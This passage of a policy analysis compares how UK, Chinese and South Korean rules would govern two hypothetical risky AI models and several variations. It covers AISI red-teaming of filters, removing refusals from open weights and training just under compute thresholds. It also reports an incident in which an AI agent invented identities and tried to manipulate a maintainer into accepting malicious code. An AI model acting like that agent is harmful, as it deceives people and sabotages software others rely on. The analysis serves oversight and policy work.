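The government could change the rule. On 6 November 2026 the national AI strategy committee adopted common criteria for AI legislation. According to Segye Ilbo's *정부, AI 입법 기준 통일…초지능·사이버보안 등 7개 TF 가동*, ministries should consider amending the AI Basic Act or another existing law before they propose a new one. This favours a fairly simple fix, such as adding a second criterion that would bring a model under Article 32.

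The same criteria call for a quick response when a danger to life or other basic rights becomes real. That is reasonable for a faulty product, which the seller can withdraw, but with B, officials who waited until someone used a protocol would be too late. Even an amendment passed the week after B's release would mainly affect the developer's next model.

The threshold could instead be lowered to 7 × 10^24 FLOP to cover B, but its developer could then train the next version on slightly less data and fall below the threshold again. Cutting B's 30 trillion training tokens by 5% would reduce its training compute to 6.84 × 10^24 FLOP and would probably have little effect on its knowledge of viruses.

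### What the British tests are good for

AISI can test both models. It would receive A before release if its developer agreed, and could ask for a version with the filters switched off. AISI has announced no testing agreement with a Chinese developer, so it would probably have to wait until B's weights were public to test it.

AISI could then test B more thoroughly than A in one respect. It could retrain B, remove its refusals and connect it to any software, as a determined attacker would, while its tests of A would be limited to what the developer allowed.

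The results would nevertheless be much more useful for A. If AISI found a way past A's hacking filter, the developer could change the filter for every customer within a week. Nobody can do this for copies of B that people have already downloaded.

AISI's findings on B could still help other people prepare. If the testers learned the step of the protocol that B explained best, they could tell DNA sellers which kinds of order to check more closely, or give ministers a reason to make screening compulsory sooner. They could also show B's developer the evidence before it published its next model. AISI could do all of this without the power to halt a release, but the findings would help only if other people chose to act on them.

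AISI could not delay the release of either model. For model A, this matters only if the developer disagrees with the findings or decides to accept the risk. Even if the UK could delay releases, that would achieve little for model B unless AISI could test it first, and the developer has no reason to give AISI access.

### A refused chatbot and a public file

China has more control over B than the other two governments do, because the developer is in China and wants to run a public service there. Officials could probably refuse the developer's filing, and they could order it to suspend the chatbot if it launched anyway. Any power they have over the weights is less clear.

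Officials would also need to learn about the danger from another source, because the filing assessment doesn't test weapons knowledge and B could score very well on it. Concordia AI's monitoring platform or AISI might provide evidence, but no rule requires officials to look for it or specifies what they should do with it.

If officials refused the chatbot but left the downloadable version online, they would remove the safer way of using B. The chatbot has a filter, user accounts and a company that can report suspicious requests, and the downloaded version has none of these.

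The refusal would still lead some novices to give up, because B has 40 billion active parameters, and probably several times as many in total, so running it takes equipment and some skill that many of them lack. Others would find a foreign website that runs B for them, and the Chinese filing rules have no effect on a site that serves only people abroad.

An official who wanted to stop the weights from being posted might try export control, since posting a file publicly is arguably providing it abroad. But the controls proposed in October 2026 fit B poorly, because B is neither very large nor closed.

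A Chinese company would probably take the file down if the CAC asked, whether or not the Interim Measures require it. An informal request could work very well before release but much less well a week later, because other people would have copies.

### If a Korean firm adapts Model B for hospitals

Now suppose, with all other facts unchanged, that a firm in Seoul downloads B, trains it on another 10 billion tokens of medical text and sells it to hospitals. The product reads laboratory results and recommends treatment for infections.

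The answer on listed uses changes from "no" to "probably", because the Act's list, in CSET's translation, includes both systems for providing health care and the use of digital medical devices. The firm still has to decide whether the effect on patients is serious enough to make the system high-impact. Eichen explains that under the guidelines, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority really reviews its output and makes the final decision. The product could therefore fall outside the category if a doctor checks each recommendation. If it counts as a medical device, however, its status depends on its class under the Digital Medical Products Act.

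The firm should document this assessment before it sells the product, but it does not have to ask the ministry to confirm it. In September 2026, the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported that the ministry had received only about ten requests for confirmation and hoped to have clearer guidelines in January 2027.

B is still below the 10^26 FLOP threshold after the extra training, which adds 6 × 40 billion × 10 billion, or 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.03% of B's original total. To reach the threshold, the firm would have to train B on about 387 trillion more tokens.

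Eichen lists changes that can make a company responsible under Article 32 for a model it did not train, including retraining at least a third of the parameters and integrating the model with high-impact AI, which is what this firm has done. But BSA describes the draft rule as applying when a modification turns a model into one that Article 32 covers. It therefore seems that a model must still meet the three conditions, and that the list only determines who then has the duties.

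If the product is high-impact, the firm must have a risk management plan. Under the guidelines, developers should test with varied scenarios and build defences against adversarial attacks, and companies that deploy AI should prevent unintended uses. A careful tester might well ask the hospital assistant how to recreate a virus, but no binding rule requires that question, and the firm could reasonably focus mostly on the risk of wrong diagnoses.

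The ministry could also order the firm to correct or suspend the assistant if it breached these duties. That would protect patients but barely affect the biological danger, because hospital doctors are among the least likely people to misuse B. The developer in China would still have no duties in South Korea, and a novice could still download the original model.

### If Model A's developer refuses to let AISI test it

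Under the original facts, no answer in the UK column would change if A's developer declined the British test. Nobody had to test A before release, and AISI could not have stopped the release. The developer would have broken no law, and the only effect would be that AISI knew less about A.

AISI could open an account after the launch, like any other customer, and try to get past the filters. This would show how well the filters worked against that attempt, but it would be a poor measure of A's full ability because the filters would still be on. The developer could also close the account if its terms forbade this kind of testing.

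The July 2026 incident shows what AISI might miss. In the most serious case, according to eWEEK, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code.

The developers' filters were off, so the model might behave differently for an ordinary customer. Access without the filters was useful because a tester with a normal account might never have learned that the model would try this.

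In response, AISI could say publicly that the developer had refused, and British government departments could decline to buy A. If the developer had let the American institute CAISI test A, AISI might learn something from its colleagues there. The developer could still launch A on schedule.

The refusal also changes little elsewhere. Any duties under Article 32 would stay the same, and the South Korean ministry could not solve the problem by sending A to its own institute, because that institute has no power to demand a model either.

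### If Model A opens to the public in China

In the last variation, A's developer accepts British testing again and offers A as a chatbot to anyone in mainland China. This changes more answers than either of the other variations, although A's abilities are the same.

The Interim Measures now apply, and a general chatbot used by the public almost certainly has to go through assessment and filing. If Chinese users' questions go to servers in the United States, the developer must also comply with Chinese rules on sending data abroad. An inspector could require the developer to explain its training data and algorithms, and an American company with a model this good at hacking might refuse.

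The filing assessment would reveal little about A's hacking skill. A could pass after giving 1,000 inoffensive answers, without an assessor ever testing whether it could attack a network. It could also fail because of its answers about Chinese history, even if it had no hacking skill.

If officials did learn what A could do, they could probably refuse the service. They could also have it blocked if the developer went ahead without complying. Blocking works better for A than for B because all of A's answers come from the developer's servers. A person in Shanghai might still get around the block, but couldn't keep a working copy of the model.

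Article 14 would also require the developer, after launch, to act against any user it discovered planning an attack. South Korea's high-impact duties include nothing comparable. The duty to cut off an attacker is one of the few in the three systems that directly addresses the danger A poses.

Refusing A would mainly keep it from users in China. Chinese hospitals and banks would be no safer from attackers abroad who used A, and their security staff would lose a useful tool.
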